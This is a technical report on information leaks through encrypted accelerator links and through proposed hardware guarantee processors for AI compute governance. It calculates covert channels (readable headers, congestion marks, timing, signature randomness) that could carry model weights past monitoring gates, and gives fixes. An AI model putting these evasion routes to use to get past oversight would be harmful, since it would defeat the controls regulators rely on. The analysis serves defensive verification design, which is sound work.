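PCIe's optional encryption, Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), works on packets. When an accelerator writes to the host's memory, it sends a header, which contains the memory address, followed by the data. According to the CXL Consortium (2021), which reuses the scheme in its own standard, IDE encrypts the data but authenticates the header without encrypting it. The table shows this basic form, which doesn't include a later option that hides part of the address.

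| Part of the traffic | Encrypted? | Authenticated? | What an observer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence number | No | No | Whether a recording has missed any packets |
| IDE prefix | No | Yes | Which encrypted stream the packet belongs to, and when its keys change |
| Header | No | Yes | Read or write, length, sending device and memory address |
| Data | Yes | Yes | Nothing but the length |
| Optional checksum of the plaintext | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
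| Integrity check | No | | Nothing about the content |
| Link checksum | No | No | Nothing about the content |
| Acknowledgements | No | No | Roughly how many packets arrived from the other side |
| Flow-control credits | No | No | How quickly the receiver is emptying its buffers |

The last two rows describe separate messages between neighbouring devices. SNIA's *Everything You Wanted to Know About PCIe*, an introduction from a storage industry association, assigns them to the data link layer, along with the sequence number and link checksum. IDE works above that layer, so the device at the receiving end of the link can detect a damaged packet and request it again before the packet is decrypted.

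An observer who can tap only the wires from the host to the accelerator can therefore estimate the traffic in the other direction. The acknowledgements show that packets are arriving, and the credits show how much buffer space they are using. PCIe counts credits separately for writes, requests that need a reply, and replies, so the observer can also tell these apart.

The sequence number reveals less than its IPsec equivalent because it has only 12 bits. A PCIe 5.0 link with 16 lanes carries about 63 gigabytes per second in each direction. If every packet contains 256 bytes of data and 40 bytes of overhead, the link carries 213 million packets per second in each direction, and the sequence number returns to zero every 19 microseconds. An observer who sees two packets a second apart can't tell from their sequence numbers how many came between them.

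IDE can protect two kinds of stream. A link stream covers all packets between two directly connected ports. A selective stream covers only packets in address or device ranges that an administrator chooses, and it passes through switches without being decrypted. As with PSP, the switches have no keys, so they need readable headers to route the packets. A link stream leaves the same header fields readable, even though the next device decrypts everything, as in MACsec.

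Packets outside the chosen ranges of a selective stream cross unencrypted, so a mistake in the ranges lets whole packets bypass encryption. Commercial controllers support this mix of encrypted and unencrypted packets. *Secure High-Speed Interfaces with Ultra Low Latency Encryption & Authentication* (Neustadter, 2022) lists a bypass mode for unprotected packets among the features of Synopsys's design.

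The prefix and integrity check add 16 bytes to each packet, or 6.3 percent of a 256-byte payload. Several packets in a stream can share one check, which cuts the overhead to 5.5 bytes per packet, or 2.1 percent, when eight packets share it. The number and size of the packets remain visible.

CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerabilities identified in PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protocol specification* (2025) describes flaws that could let a local attacker influence the data a device receives. A correction to the specification addresses these flaws but doesn't hide the traffic pattern.

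### What a memory address can reveal

A readable PCIe address can reveal what the accelerator is working on because it identifies a place in memory, whereas an Ethernet address identifies a machine.

Suppose a language model keeps its table of token vectors in the host's memory. The table has 128,000 rows of 8,192 bytes, one for each token. The accelerator requests a row whenever it processes a token. IDE encrypts the row, but the address in the request shows which row it is. An observer who knows where the table starts and how the host has arranged it can read the text from the addresses. A recommendation system could leak in the same way if its rows represented customers or products.

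PCIe 6.0 added partial header encryption as an option. *Partial Header Encryption in Integrity and Data Encryption for PCIe* (Chhabriya, 2024) says the option is meant to prevent side-channel attacks that analyse the headers. An administrator can choose how many of the lower address bits to encrypt. The table applies each setting to this example, assuming that the token table occupies consecutive addresses and doesn't cross a boundary between the largest regions.

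| Address bits encrypted | Region in which addresses look alike | Rows that look alike | Information left about each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 bytes | 1 | 17 bits |
| 2 to 17 | 256 KiB | 32 | 12 bits |
| 2 to 25 | 64 MiB | 8,192 | 4 bits |
| 2 to 33 | 16 GiB | All 128,000 | 0 |
| 2 to 41 | 4 TiB | All 128,000 | 0 |

Even at the lowest setting, the observer would have only 32 candidates for each token and could probably use a language model to choose between them, much as Weiss and colleagues did with token lengths.

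The option also encrypts any byte-enable fields, which show which bytes a request concerns in its first and last four-byte words. The upper address bits stay readable because switches may need them for routing. If a switch sends adjacent 64 MiB regions to different devices, it could not route packets if encryption hid an address's position within a 16 GiB region. This constraint limits selective streams more than link streams, because the switch has the keys for a link stream.

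Addresses can also serve as a large covert channel. Suppose a malicious program on an accelerator can write to any aligned 256-byte block in a 16 GiB region of host memory. It can choose among 2^26 addresses, so each write can signal 26 bits. At 213 million writes per second, it could leak up to 5.5 gigabits per second, or a one-gigabyte file in about 1.4 seconds. Encrypting address bits 2 to 25 would cut the channel to 8 bits per write, and the next setting would close it.

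The program could still use packet lengths, because the header's length field stays readable. PCIe measures length in four-byte words, so a write of up to 256 bytes can have any of 64 lengths and signal six bits. Packet lengths alone therefore allow at least 1.3 gigabits per second at the same packet rate.

### CXL: encrypting fixed-size units

CXL (Compute Express Link) runs over PCIe's wiring and lets processors and accelerators share memory. Its CXL.io protocol follows PCIe's encryption rules. CXL.cache and CXL.mem, which handle shared memory, encrypt fixed-size units called flits instead of packets.

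In CXL's original format, a flit has 528 bits, including a 32-bit header that is authenticated but not encrypted. The header describes the flit's layout and carries flow-control credits. Memory addresses are in the encrypted part, so CXL hides them without a separate option. An observer can still learn something about the mix of messages from the layout.

CXL can hide the addresses because every switch on the path decrypts the flits. The CXL Consortium explains that one integrity check covers many flits, whose contents may be going to different places, so a switch can't forward them all to one destination as a protected group. Giving each flit its own check would allow that but use too much bandwidth. An operator therefore has to trust the switches, as with MACsec.

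Each check has 96 bits. How many flits share it depends on whether the receiver waits for the check before using the data:

| Flit format | Mode | Flits per check | Size of the check compared with the flits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 528 bits | Containment (wait) | 5 | 3.6% |
| 528 bits | Skid (use at once) | 128 | 0.14% |
| 256 bytes | Containment (wait) | 2 | 2.3% |
| 256 bytes | Skid (use at once) | 32 | 0.15% |

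The figures for the larger flits come from Cadence, a chip-design software company. Skid mode adds almost no delay, but a device may act on altered data before it detects the change.

Fixed-size flits hide the length of individual messages but not the amount of traffic. The CXL Consortium says flits can arrive in bursts. If a link goes idle partway through a group, the sender may end the group early and send its check so that the receiver doesn't have to wait. An observer can tell from that message that a burst has ended.

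CXL also leaves some control messages unencrypted, including one that warns that data is corrupt, or "poisoned". A later change to the standard (CXL Consortium, 2024) authenticates that message's four bits of information but leaves them readable. The rest of the flit is reserved and is neither encrypted nor authenticated. A malicious chip could put data in the reserved bits, so a monitor like Rushby's censor should check that they have their expected values.

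### Which accelerator links have encryption

NVIDIA introduced NVLink encryption with its Blackwell generation, announced in 2024. The previous generation, Hopper, can protect traffic between the host and the accelerator but sends NVLink traffic unencrypted. The older P100 and V100 accelerators, which researchers used for the attacks described below, don't encrypt NVLink either.

NVLink is proprietary, and its public documentation isn't detailed enough for a field-by-field table like the one for PCIe. In *NVBleed*, Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025) worked out part of the older packet format, finding that a packet on the P100 and V100 carries 32 to 256 bytes of data in steps of 32. To fetch data, an accelerator sends a small request and receives a larger reply. If encrypted NVLink keeps this format, an observer could still tell which way the data is moving and estimate the size of each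 transfer to within 32 bytes.

UALink is a competing standard from AMD, Intel and other companies. Its first specification, published in 2025, includes an optional security layer that encrypts and authenticates traffic between accelerators. Any switch that forwards this traffic without decrypting it must be able to read at least its destination. As with PSP, encrypting the contents would therefore not hide which accelerators communicate and when.

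### Recognising work from delays on NVLink

Two programs on different accelerators can compete for the same NVLink connection. When one sends a lot of data, the other's transfers take longer. An attacker can repeatedly time small transfers and use the delays to infer what the other program is doing. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the attacker never sees the other program's packets.

The first demonstration, *Beyond the Bridge* (Zhang, Nazaraliyev and colleagues, 2024), used only two V100s and four molecular-dynamics programs. The patterns of delay were visibly different, but the researchers hadn't yet trained a classifier to tell the programs apart.

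NVBleed, by many of the same researchers, tested 18 applications: eight molecular-dynamics programs and ten AI models in training. It used one machine with eight P100s and a Google Cloud machine with eight V100s. The attacker could measure delays and also read NVIDIA's performance counters, which developers use to track how much data crosses a link. On a shared link, some counters included other users' traffic.

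The table shows the best result for each setup. The F1 score combines precision and recall, and is low if either is low. Guessing would score about 6 percent.

| Accelerators used by the victim | P100, delays only | P100, delays and counters | V100, delays only | V100, delays and counters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82.7% | 92.2% | 96.8% | 97.8% |
| 4 | 88.0% | 95.4% | 89.2% | 88.6% |
| 8 | 82.3% | 90.9% | 73.4% | 85.4% |

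Zhang and colleagues recorded each application 50 times and kept a fifth of the recordings for testing, which gives 180 tests per setup. One extra error changes the accuracy by more than half a percentage point, so the drop for four V100s, from 89.2 to 88.6 percent, is probably noise. The larger gains from counters on the P100s are more convincing.

The AI models were tiny by current standards. They included AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet-50, all training on images of handwritten digits. VGG16, the largest, normally has about 138 million parameters, around one five-hundredth as many as the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example. The attacker had to choose from a known list of applications, and the tests didn't cover the details of a model's layers.

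In another test, the attacker tried to recognise which of 50 cartoon characters the victim was rendering in Blender, a 3D graphics program. This is closer to spying on what a user is doing, because the program stayed the same and only the data changed. The best F1 score was 86.9 percent with delays alone and 91.6 percent with counters, compared with 2 percent for guessing. The background, camera angle and resolution were always the same, so recognising a character in ordinary work would be harder.

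### A leak between virtual machines

Cloud providers often divide a computer into virtual machines to keep customers' work separate. Zhang and colleagues also recognised the Blender characters when the attacker and victim were in different virtual machines, with an F1 score of 88.6 percent. The victim used two V100s and the attacker used two others. The victim's data didn't cross the link between the two pairs, but the attacker's counters still showed a related pattern.

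The researchers rented one machine with four V100s and divided it into two virtual machines themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that an ordinary Google customer could spy on a stranger. A real attacker would first need a virtual machine on the same computer as the victim, with an NVLink connection between their accelerators. NVBleed relies on earlier studies for the claim that attackers can arrange to share a computer.

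The attacker also needs access to the counters. NVIDIA released a driver update in 2019 that can restrict this access, but some cloud providers let customers install older drivers in their own virtual machines. A provider can stop this only with a restriction that customers can't undo.

Restricting the counters would help more against this attack than against programs that share a link directly. In the Blender test within one virtual machine, the attacker still scored over 83 percent using delays in place of the missing counter values. Reading the counters only once per second lowered the score but left it above 40 percent. Blocking precise clocks would also make the attack harder, but legitimate programs use them, and an attacker may be able to build a substitute.

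Neither study tested encrypted NVLink or NVSwitch, which connects the accelerators in newer machines, so their accuracy figures can't be applied to Blackwell. Encrypted traffic could still leak information in the same way, though, because packets still take time to send and compete for the same link.

### How much a cooperating program could send

The same delays work as a covert channel if a malicious program deliberately creates them. The table gives the highest rates in the two studies. The last column is calculated from the raw rates, without allowing for errors.

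| Hardware and signal | Rate | Errors | Time for 1 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100, delays (2024) | 45.5 kb/s | 3.2% | 49 hours |
| V100, delays (2025) | 70.6 kb/s | 4.8% | 31 hours |
| P100, delays (2025) | 60.7 kb/s | 1.9% | 37 hours |
| V100, counters (2025) | 1.9 kb/s | 7.5% | 49 days |
| P100, counters (2025) | 1.4 kb/s | 8.8% | 67 days |

Correcting the errors uses some of the bits sent. If the errors were independent bit flips, the V100's 70.6 kilobits per second would provide at most about 51 kilobits per second of reliable data and the P100's 60.7 at most about 53, so the V100's higher raw speed would give it no advantage.

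Either one could leak a 256-bit key in a few milliseconds, but both are far slower than readable header fields on a fast link. For example, the two ECN bits on an 800-gigabit Ethernet link can carry up to 49 megabits per second, almost 700 times the V100's raw rate.

### Fixed time slots and their delay

Temporal partitioning is one way to stop programs from affecting each other's timing. It gives each program fixed time slots on the shared link. If a program has nothing to send, its slot stays empty and no other program may use it. Other programs' transfers therefore take the same time whether that program is busy or idle.

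Ordinary bandwidth guarantees aren't enough to stop timing leaks between users, because they usually promise each user a minimum but let others borrow unused capacity. Wassel, Gao and colleagues point out in *Networks on Chip with Provable Security Properties* (2014) that this borrowing makes one user's timing depend on another's.

They designed fixed slots for the network inside a processor, where a packet may pass through several routers. In the simple version, the whole network serves one group of users at a time, and a packet may have to wait for its group's turn at every router. The longest delay on an otherwise empty network is:

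*delay = H × P + H × (D − 1)*

Here H is the number of hops, P is the number of clock cycles each router takes, and D is the number of groups. With six hops, four cycles per router and 16 groups, the delay is 24 + 90 = 114 cycles.

Wassel and colleagues staggered the slots so that a packet reaches the next router just as its group's turn begins there, like a car meeting a series of green lights. The packet then waits only when it enters the network, changes direction or leaves. With n dimensions in the network, the longest delay becomes:

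*delay = H × P + (n + 1) × (D − 1)*

On a flat grid, n is 2, so the same packet takes at most 24 + 45 = 69 cycles. In simulations with 64 routers and 16 groups, staggering cut the average added delay from 66 cycles to 19. The researchers also traced information through the logic gates of a two-group version of the circuit that assigns the slots and confirmed that neither group could affect the other's turns.

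Staggering helps because there are several routers in a row. Where accelerators share a single switch, messages wait in only one place, so the delay depends mainly on the number of users and the length of their slots. If eight users have one-microsecond slots, a small message may wait seven microseconds. A large transfer takes eight times as long as it would with the whole link, even when the other seven users are idle.

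Fixed slots can reduce performance much more when the hardware needs time to finish one user's work before starting another's. *Memory Bandwidth Reservation in the Cloud to Avoid Information Leakage* (Gundu, Sreekumar and colleagues, 2014) simulated eight programs sharing a memory controller. Each slot lasted 80 nanoseconds, but the controller had to stop accepting commands for the last two-thirds of it. This and the long waits between turns slowed the programs by 74 percent on average. An improved version reduced the slowdown to 61 percent.

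Gundu and colleagues proposed giving each program a fixed share of the bandwidth over a longer period while letting the programs' requests mix. The controller delays requests above a program's share and adds dummy requests when a program sends too few. The slowdown was less than 1 percent with periods of about 2.6 microseconds and 8 percent with periods of 40 nanoseconds.

The smaller slowdown comes with a weaker guarantee, because the programs still compete for memory within each period. The researchers argue that little leaks, but they leave measuring it to future work. Their simulation also left unused shares idle instead of sending dummy requests. Nine of the eleven workloads ran eight copies of one program, so equal shares suited them well. Users with very different needs could be slowed more, unless the operator gave them unequal shares.

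### Hiding volume on a dedicated link and through a switch

Time slots stop one tenant from measuring another's traffic, but someone tapping a cable could still see which slots are full. Hiding the volume also requires encrypted dummy traffic. None of these studies measures the overhead of dummy traffic on PCIe or NVLink, so the estimates below are inferred from how the links work.

Traffic patterns are easiest to hide on a dedicated link between two devices. High-speed links generally keep transmitting when they have no data, so that the receiver stays synchronised with the sender. Their idle signal isn't secret, so an observer can recognise it. Replacing it with encrypted dummy data would make idle and busy periods look alike, as on the KW-26, without taking capacity from other devices.

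A full PCIe 5.0 link would carry about 5.4 petabytes per day in each direction. As with a MACsec privacy channel on a private cable, the operator would pay mainly for energy and encryption hardware. They would also have to turn off power-saving modes that let the link slow down or sleep.

PCIe's current encryption wouldn't be enough to hide dummy packets, because the readable headers would distinguish them from real ones. Acknowledgements and credits could also reveal which packets are dummies. For example, a receiver might return credits immediately for a dummy but take longer for real data. The encryption would have to cover these messages too, or the devices would have to send them in a pattern that doesn't depend on the data.

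With a switch, the overhead of dummy traffic depends on which observers it must protect against. If the operator trusts the switch to decrypt traffic, each cable can work as a dedicated link, with the switch discarding incoming dummies and creating new ones for its outgoing cables. An outsider tapping a cable would then learn nothing about the volume of real traffic, but someone with access to the switch's internals could still tell which data was real. Other tenants might also notice delays inside the switch, so it would still need to assign them fixed time slots or shares of its capacity.

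If the switch can't decrypt traffic, it can't discard the dummies, so it has to deliver them, and they compete with real data for bandwidth on its output links. Each accelerator also has to send at a constant rate to every possible destination, because the readable addresses would otherwise show which accelerators are working together.

Suppose 72 accelerators share a set of switches, and each can send 900 gigabytes per second, roughly as in one of NVIDIA's Blackwell racks. If each accelerator divides that capacity equally among the other 71, each destination gets 12.7 gigabytes per second. This would badly slow pipeline parallelism, since an accelerator sending results to one neighbour could send them at only 1/71 of the normal speed.

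Protection could slow the combining of gradients much less, depending on the method. In the earlier example, 64 accelerators each send 276 gigabytes per training step, which takes about 0.3 seconds without protection. With ring all-reduce, each accelerator sends everything to one neighbour, so the protected transfer would take about 22 seconds. If each accelerator instead exchanged pieces directly with the other 63, it would send the same total but only 4.4 gigabytes to each. That would take about 0.35 seconds, because the real traffic would nearly fill the channels that the operator has to keep running anyway.

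## A guarantee processor at the network interface

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes a device that would sit between an AI accelerator and everything it communicates with. The device would check whether the owner keeps to agreed rules, such as a cap on the computing used for one model, and it could encrypt, limit or block the traffic. The full system, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), consists of an auditable guarantee processor and a secure enclosure that either shows signs of tampering or disables the accelerator in response to it.

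A guarantee processor has to satisfy two parties who don't trust each other. The owner wants to keep its models and methods secret from competitors, and often from the regulator too. The regulator wants to be sure the owner can't move data past the agreed limits. A readable header field can be a problem for both, because an eavesdropper may learn about the owner's work from it and the owner may use it to move data past those limits.

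### The interlock

Petrie and Aarne use the term "interlock" for a component on the accelerator's main data path. All data and instructions for the accelerator pass through it, so the guarantee processor can watch or control them without trusting the accelerator.

The interlock could be part of the accelerator chip, a small chip beside it, part of its memory, or a separate relay further out. The closer it is to the chip, the faster it has to work. An H100 accelerator exchanges about 3 terabytes per second with its memory, 900 gigabytes per second over NVLink and 128 gigabytes per second over PCIe. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting this traffic would take the equivalent of 11, 3 and 0.5 percent of the H100's own computing power, respectively. By the same method, encrypting one direction of an 800-gigabit network port would take about 0.4 percent. They roughly guess that AI developers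 would normally accept a cost increase of 1 or 2 percent.

They consider the network card the most promising place for outsiders to build an interlock. Modern cards run at up to 800 gigabits per second and already contain encryption hardware and small processors. A data centre can also replace the card without redesigning the accelerator. The main obstacle is that large cloud companies already have their own cards and protocols, which would be expensive to replace.

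However, NVLink traffic doesn't pass through the network card. In NVIDIA's racks of 72 accelerators, the secure enclosure would therefore have to surround the whole rack, or NVLink would need its own gate. The racks also connect to a management network for monitoring the hardware and to a front-end network that leads to storage and the internet. A leak calculation for the network card covers none of these connections.

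### Forming an encrypted cluster

The gate controls where data can go by controlling the keys. Petrie and Aarne describe these steps:

1. The operator declares which devices will send data to which others, with an identifier for each device.
2. The guarantee processor at each accelerator reads the declaration and lists the devices it has to send to.
3. It obtains their public keys. It can ask an external governance system, which may also set limits on bandwidth or time, or it can look them up in a local table.
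4. It generates a random session key and loads it into its outgoing encryption hardware.
5. It encrypts the session key for each approved partner and sends it to them.
6. Each partner decrypts the key and may check that the sender has approval.
7. The partner loads the key into its incoming decryption hardware.

A device that isn't on the list has no key, so it can't read the data even if someone connects it to the network, but it can still read the headers. The possible attacks that Petrie and Aarne identify include secret bridges between supposedly separate clusters. If the accelerator can influence a readable field, the owner may not need a bridge, because an undeclared device can receive data just by reading that field.

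If step 3 uses a request to an external system, the owner discloses the size and membership of every cluster before the work begins, which Petrie and Aarne consider useful for international transparency. Using a local table doesn't require the owner to disclose this to anyone.

Each sender uses one session key for all its partners, because AI jobs often send the same data to many accelerators. Readable packet numbers could therefore reveal the sender's total traffic, as in Ultra Ethernet's shared-key mode.

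### Traffic patterns as evidence

Petrie and Aarne don't discuss traffic analysis, padding or which header fields would stay readable. They suggest AES-GCM, a common encryption method that can authenticate readable data along with encrypted data, but they don't specify what would be left readable. When they discuss snooping on a cable, they are concerned with the contents of the traffic, such as model weights.

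Traffic patterns between accelerators could help the guarantee processor check what a job is doing, alongside power use, memory contents and the accelerator's instructions. An eavesdropper could use the same traffic patterns against the owner, since the timing of training traffic can reveal how a job is organised and its volume can suggest the size of the model.

Petrie and Aarne discuss side channels only for the encryption hardware, which shouldn't reveal secrets through its timing or power use. They also describe a cheaper scheme that leaves traffic unencrypted and authenticates a random sample of it. The hardware would probably have to run all the time, so that an attacker couldn't tell from its activity which data it was authenticating. The same reasoning applies to the network cable, but they don't discuss that.

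One of their mechanisms could add a leak. To enforce a cap on computing, each interlock keeps a log of the floating-point operations (FLOPs) of every accelerator that could have influenced its data, and sends the whole log ahead of any data for another accelerator. Each entry takes at least 28 bytes, so a job with 1,000 accelerators would add about 28 kilobytes, or seven packets of 4,096 bytes. Encryption hides the entries but not the extra length, so an observer could estimate the number of accelerators. Padding every log to 30 megabytes, enough for about a million entries, would hide the number. This would add only 0.3 milliseconds to each transfer at 800 gigabits per second, but that is a long delay for a small message.

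### Prototypes and replies

Nobody appears to have published a working network interlock for AI accelerators. Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype, but it measures power use. *TNIC* (Giantsidi, Pritzi and colleagues, 2025) describes the design of a network card with a small, formally verified security component, but the card is meant for cloud systems in general, not for limiting the use of accelerators.

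*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares the guarantee processor with other ways of monitoring accelerators. It finds a single processor in an enclosure easier to protect physically, but calls it a single point of failure. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) instead considers network taps that would record random samples of the data entering and leaving accelerators. It says taps on the links of individual chips would be very difficult to add, while taps on network cards or switches would capture less. The recordings would be of limited use if accelerators could exchange a lot of data in other ways, so inspectors would also have to verify limits on side channels.

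*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest reply to the leakage problem, a gateway that would sit where a whole data centre connects to the outside world. The gateway would rewrite header fields, hold packets briefly and release them on a fixed schedule. It would also send a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the contents to an inspector, who could later ask the owner to produce the data behind a particular hash. The design is still conceptual. The researchers' software simulation ran at about 39 megabits per second, roughly 1/20,000 of the speed of an 800-gigabit port.

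### What would cross the gate

The table lists what would probably stay readable outside an interlock if the cluster uses ordinary Ethernet and IP. It also includes messages that the gate requires to operate, some of which the devices could encrypt for a particular recipient. Limits on the owner include restrictions on who may receive data, how much may leave and how much outside data may enter.

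| What crosses | Who can read it | What it reveals about the owner's work | How it could weaken a limit on the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network addresses | Switches, anyone tapping the cable | Which machines work together | Up to 6 bits per packet with 64 approved partners |
| Priority bits | Switches, anyone tapping the cable | Which traffic is urgent | Up to 6 bits per packet if the card copies them |
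| Congestion marks | Switches, anyone tapping the cable | Where the network is busy | Up to 2 bits per packet outward, and about 1 inward |
| Packet sizes and timing | Switches, anyone tapping the cable | Training steps, perhaps the model's size | Depends on how freely the accelerator can vary them |
| Key and packet numbers | Switches, anyone tapping the cable | When jobs start and how much each card sends | Little, if the gate generates them |
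| Pause frames or credits | The next device, anyone tapping the cable | When a receiver falls behind | A yes-or-no signal in each short period |
| Cluster request | The approving body | The size and membership of the cluster | Little, if the format is fixed |
| Signed report | Whoever receives it | Anything from one result to a full log | Free fields, and perhaps the signature |
| "All OK" signal | Whoever monitors the enclosures | Which accelerators are in service | At most 1 bit per scheduled signal |
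| Rule updates and licences | Anyone, if published | Nothing directly | Unexplained data could enter with them |

In Petrie and Aarne's design, the optional "all OK" signal is a regular report from each accelerator that nobody has tampered with it. Inspectors would investigate any accelerator that stopped reporting. An owner could fake a fault to send a message, but not often. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a 200,000-accelerator cluster would have about 96 genuine hardware failures a day. If the owner could control exactly when each failure interrupted a reply, the failures could carry about one kilobit a day in total.

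### Writing the header at the gate

A network card can avoid some of the leaks that IPsec allows. An IPsec gateway copies the congestion bits outward because routers on the red side may already have marked the packet. There are normally no routers between an accelerator and its network card, so the card has no marks to preserve. It can write the same "ECN-capable" value on every outgoing packet, which closes the outward channel without disabling congestion control.

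Priority can work similarly. The operator could declare a priority for each pair of devices when forming the cluster, and the card would use it for every packet between them. An observer could still see the priority, but the accelerator couldn't change it from packet to packet. If a pair needs both urgent and ordinary traffic, the gate could allow two values and limit how often the traffic switches between them.

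Other fields have to vary, such as the port numbers that switches use for load balancing. An accelerator that chose them could leak data through them, but if the gate chose them alone, the owner would have to trust the gate. In the gateway of Cankaya and colleagues, the owner and the inspector each commit to a random number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two, so neither can control the result. Both can also check that the device used the right value, because optical splitters give each side a copy of its output.

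A guarantee processor built into the card can write all of these fields itself. A separate relay between an untrusted card and the switch would have to overwrite the card's values and translate them back in incoming packets, as NetWarden does with TCP sequence numbers.

Incoming congestion marks are a more serious problem here than on an ordinary IPsec tunnel, because the gate may have to limit how much data enters. If an agreement allows 10^26 FLOPs per model, an owner could try to exceed the limit by training a model up to it, saving the weights and loading them into a "new" job as external data. Petrie and Aarne suggest making such data wait about three months, so that reaching ten times the limit would take at least 30 months. Small amounts could enter without explanation, but the interlock would keep a running total.

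That total wouldn't include congestion marks. At one bit per packet, an 800-gigabit port with 4,096-byte packets could receive at most 24.4 megabits per second through them, so one terabyte of saved weights could enter in just under four days. The remedy is for the card to respond to congestion itself instead of passing the marks on. Congestion would then affect the accelerator only by slowing its transfers. If a program could distinguish four speeds in every millisecond, it could receive at most 2 kilobits per second, and the same terabyte would take about 127 years.

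### Signed reports as a bypass

The guarantee processor must also report whether the owner has followed the rules. Petrie and Aarne suggest a signed certificate that the owner can show to a regulator. This certificate is also a bypass, because it carries information to outsiders from a device with access to the owner's secrets.

A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce and anyone with the matching public key can check. Many common methods mix a random number into each signature, so the same report can have an enormous number of valid signatures. In 1983, Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories pointed out that a sender can hide a message in the choice of signature, which he called a subliminal channel. The intended recipient can recover the message, while everyone else sees a valid signature on an ordinary report.

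Simmons was interested in equipment for checking compliance with treaties. The country that hosts the equipment wants to read each report before it leaves, to check that it contains only the agreed information. A subliminal channel defeats that inspection. Simmons later said that he had found one in a plan for monitoring missiles under the SALT II arms treaty. Some details of that story are uncertain, and a cryptology blog post, *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018), reports a reader's doubts about the background. The post also says the NSA thought the leak would have been easy to prevent in practice.

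The owner of a flexHEG accelerator is in the same position as that host country. If the designer or manufacturer of the guarantee processor has tampered with it, it could leak the owner's secrets in reports that pass the owner's inspection. A compromised processor could also help the owner by sending out data that the gate is supposed to block.

The table gives upper limits for a report sent once a day. The second row counts every bit of the signature as available to carry leaked data, which overstates the leak for any real method.

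| Design of the report | Most it can leak, bits per report |
|---|---|
| Detailed FLOP log for 1,000 accelerators, without counting the signature | 224,000 |
| Pass or fail, with a randomised 64-byte signature | 513 |
| Pass or fail, only one valid signature, sent at any second of the day | 17 |
| Pass or fail, only one valid signature, sent at a fixed time | 1 |

A fixed length removes spare space from the report and hides how many accelerators it covers. A fixed schedule stops the sender from using the timing or number of reports to signal. The sender could still signal through the result itself, but a false "fail" would probably prompt an investigation. A detailed log is much worse for the owner, even if nobody abuses it, because it shows how much computing each accelerator did. Petrie and Aarne want such logs so that auditors can combine several pieces of data without counting the same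 work twice. The guarantee processors could do this among themselves over their encrypted links and release only the final result.

The reporting schedule matters little if the signature is random. Even a device that sends only one report a year could leak a 256-bit key in that report's 64-byte signature.

Deterministic signing always produces the same signature for a given report and key, which makes it harder to leak information through signatures undetected. *Algorithm Substitution Attacks from a Steganographic Perspective* (2017) proves that an attacker can replace any randomised algorithm with one that leaks information through its choice of outputs, and that the replacement is hard to detect if the original has enough randomness. It also proves that any such replacement for a deterministic algorithm is detectable, because at some point its output must differ from the original's.

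Someone still has to know the correct output. In some methods, including the basic form of RSA signing, each report has only one valid signature, so ordinary signature verification is enough. In other methods, the signer is supposed to derive its "random" number from the report and the signing key. A different number would also produce a valid signature, so someone without the signing key can't tell whether the device followed the procedure. Petrie and Aarne would prefer quantum-resistant signatures, but the main standards for them have this weakness.

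They also suggest a precaution against tampering that could solve the problem. Several guarantee processors from different manufacturers would run the same instructions and compare their outputs. If they used the same signing key and signed deterministically, any difference between their signatures would show that at least one processor was faulty or compromised. Randomised signatures would differ even if every processor worked correctly.

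Desmedt's *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature* proposed methods designed to have no subliminal channel and gave treaty verification as an application. Such a method protects only the signature, so the report also needs a fixed format. Otherwise, the device could send a message through any date or serial number it can choose.

The owner can control when reports are sent. In Cankaya and colleagues' gateway, the inspector's processor computes the hashes, but the owner's device forwards them and controls the exact timing. The inspector watches the output through an optical splitter to check that the owner hasn't altered them. A similar arrangement would let a flexHEG owner release each report on schedule without being able to change it.

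### Updates and licences

The rules would change over time, so the guarantee processor has to accept updates. In Petrie and Aarne's scheme, it installs an update only if enough members of an agreed group have signed it, for example seven out of ten. To make updates compulsory, the accelerator could require a new licence every few months, and each licence would specify the oldest version of the rules it still allows. The licences could arrive through an inward-only data diode.

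A diode stops the licence channel from leaking the owner's secrets, but it doesn't control what comes in. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state might plant a hidden weakness that lets a particular signal sabotage accelerators. Seven randomised 64-byte signatures can carry up to 3,584 bits, far more than such a signal would need. Deterministic signing would narrow this channel as well. Owners could also insist on the same licence for every device and compare copies with each other, so that nobody could aim a hidden message at one company.

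An update is much larger than a licence. A one-megabyte update contains eight million bits, and a cap on its size would do little to keep out a malicious instruction. Owners would have to inspect the code, which is one reason Petrie and Aarne want it to be open source.

### A leak budget for one 800-gigabit port

A designer can calculate how long each channel would take to leak something the gate must keep in, such as one terabyte of model weights. The port itself would take ten seconds at full speed. The figures below assume 4,096-byte packets, or 24.4 million packets per second. Real leaks would be slower than these figures.

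| What an undeclared listener could read | Ceiling | Time for 1 TB |
|---|---|---|
| Choice among 64 approved partners for each packet | 146 Mb/s | 15 hours |
| Six priority bits, copied from the accelerator | 146 Mb/s | 15 hours |
| Two congestion bits, copied from the accelerator | 49 Mb/s | 46 hours |
| One yes-or-no pause every 100 microseconds | 10 kb/s | 25 years |
| One randomised 64-byte signature per minute | 8.5 b/s | 30,000 years |
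| Six-bit field that may change once a second | 6 b/s | 42,000 years |
| One "all OK" signal per minute | 0.02 b/s | 15 million years |

Together, the first three rows could leak the weights in about six and a half hours. The last four hardly matter for a file of this size, so the designer should deal with the per-packet fields first. The figure for the six-bit field again assumes that the gate reads it at a fixed moment each second.

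A budget for one port can understate the total leak, because a program could send a different part of the model through each port. NVIDIA's 72-accelerator racks have one network card for each accelerator. With an 800-gigabit port on each card, the two congestion bits could leak the terabyte from one rack in 38 minutes, compared with 46 hours through one port. In a cluster of 100,000 ports, even the six-bit field that changes once a second would leak a total of 600 kilobits per second, cutting the time to leak the terabyte from 42,000 years to about five months. The gates could keep that time above a year by allowing only four values in the field instead of 64, which would reduce the total to 200 kilobits per second and make the leak take at least 15 months.

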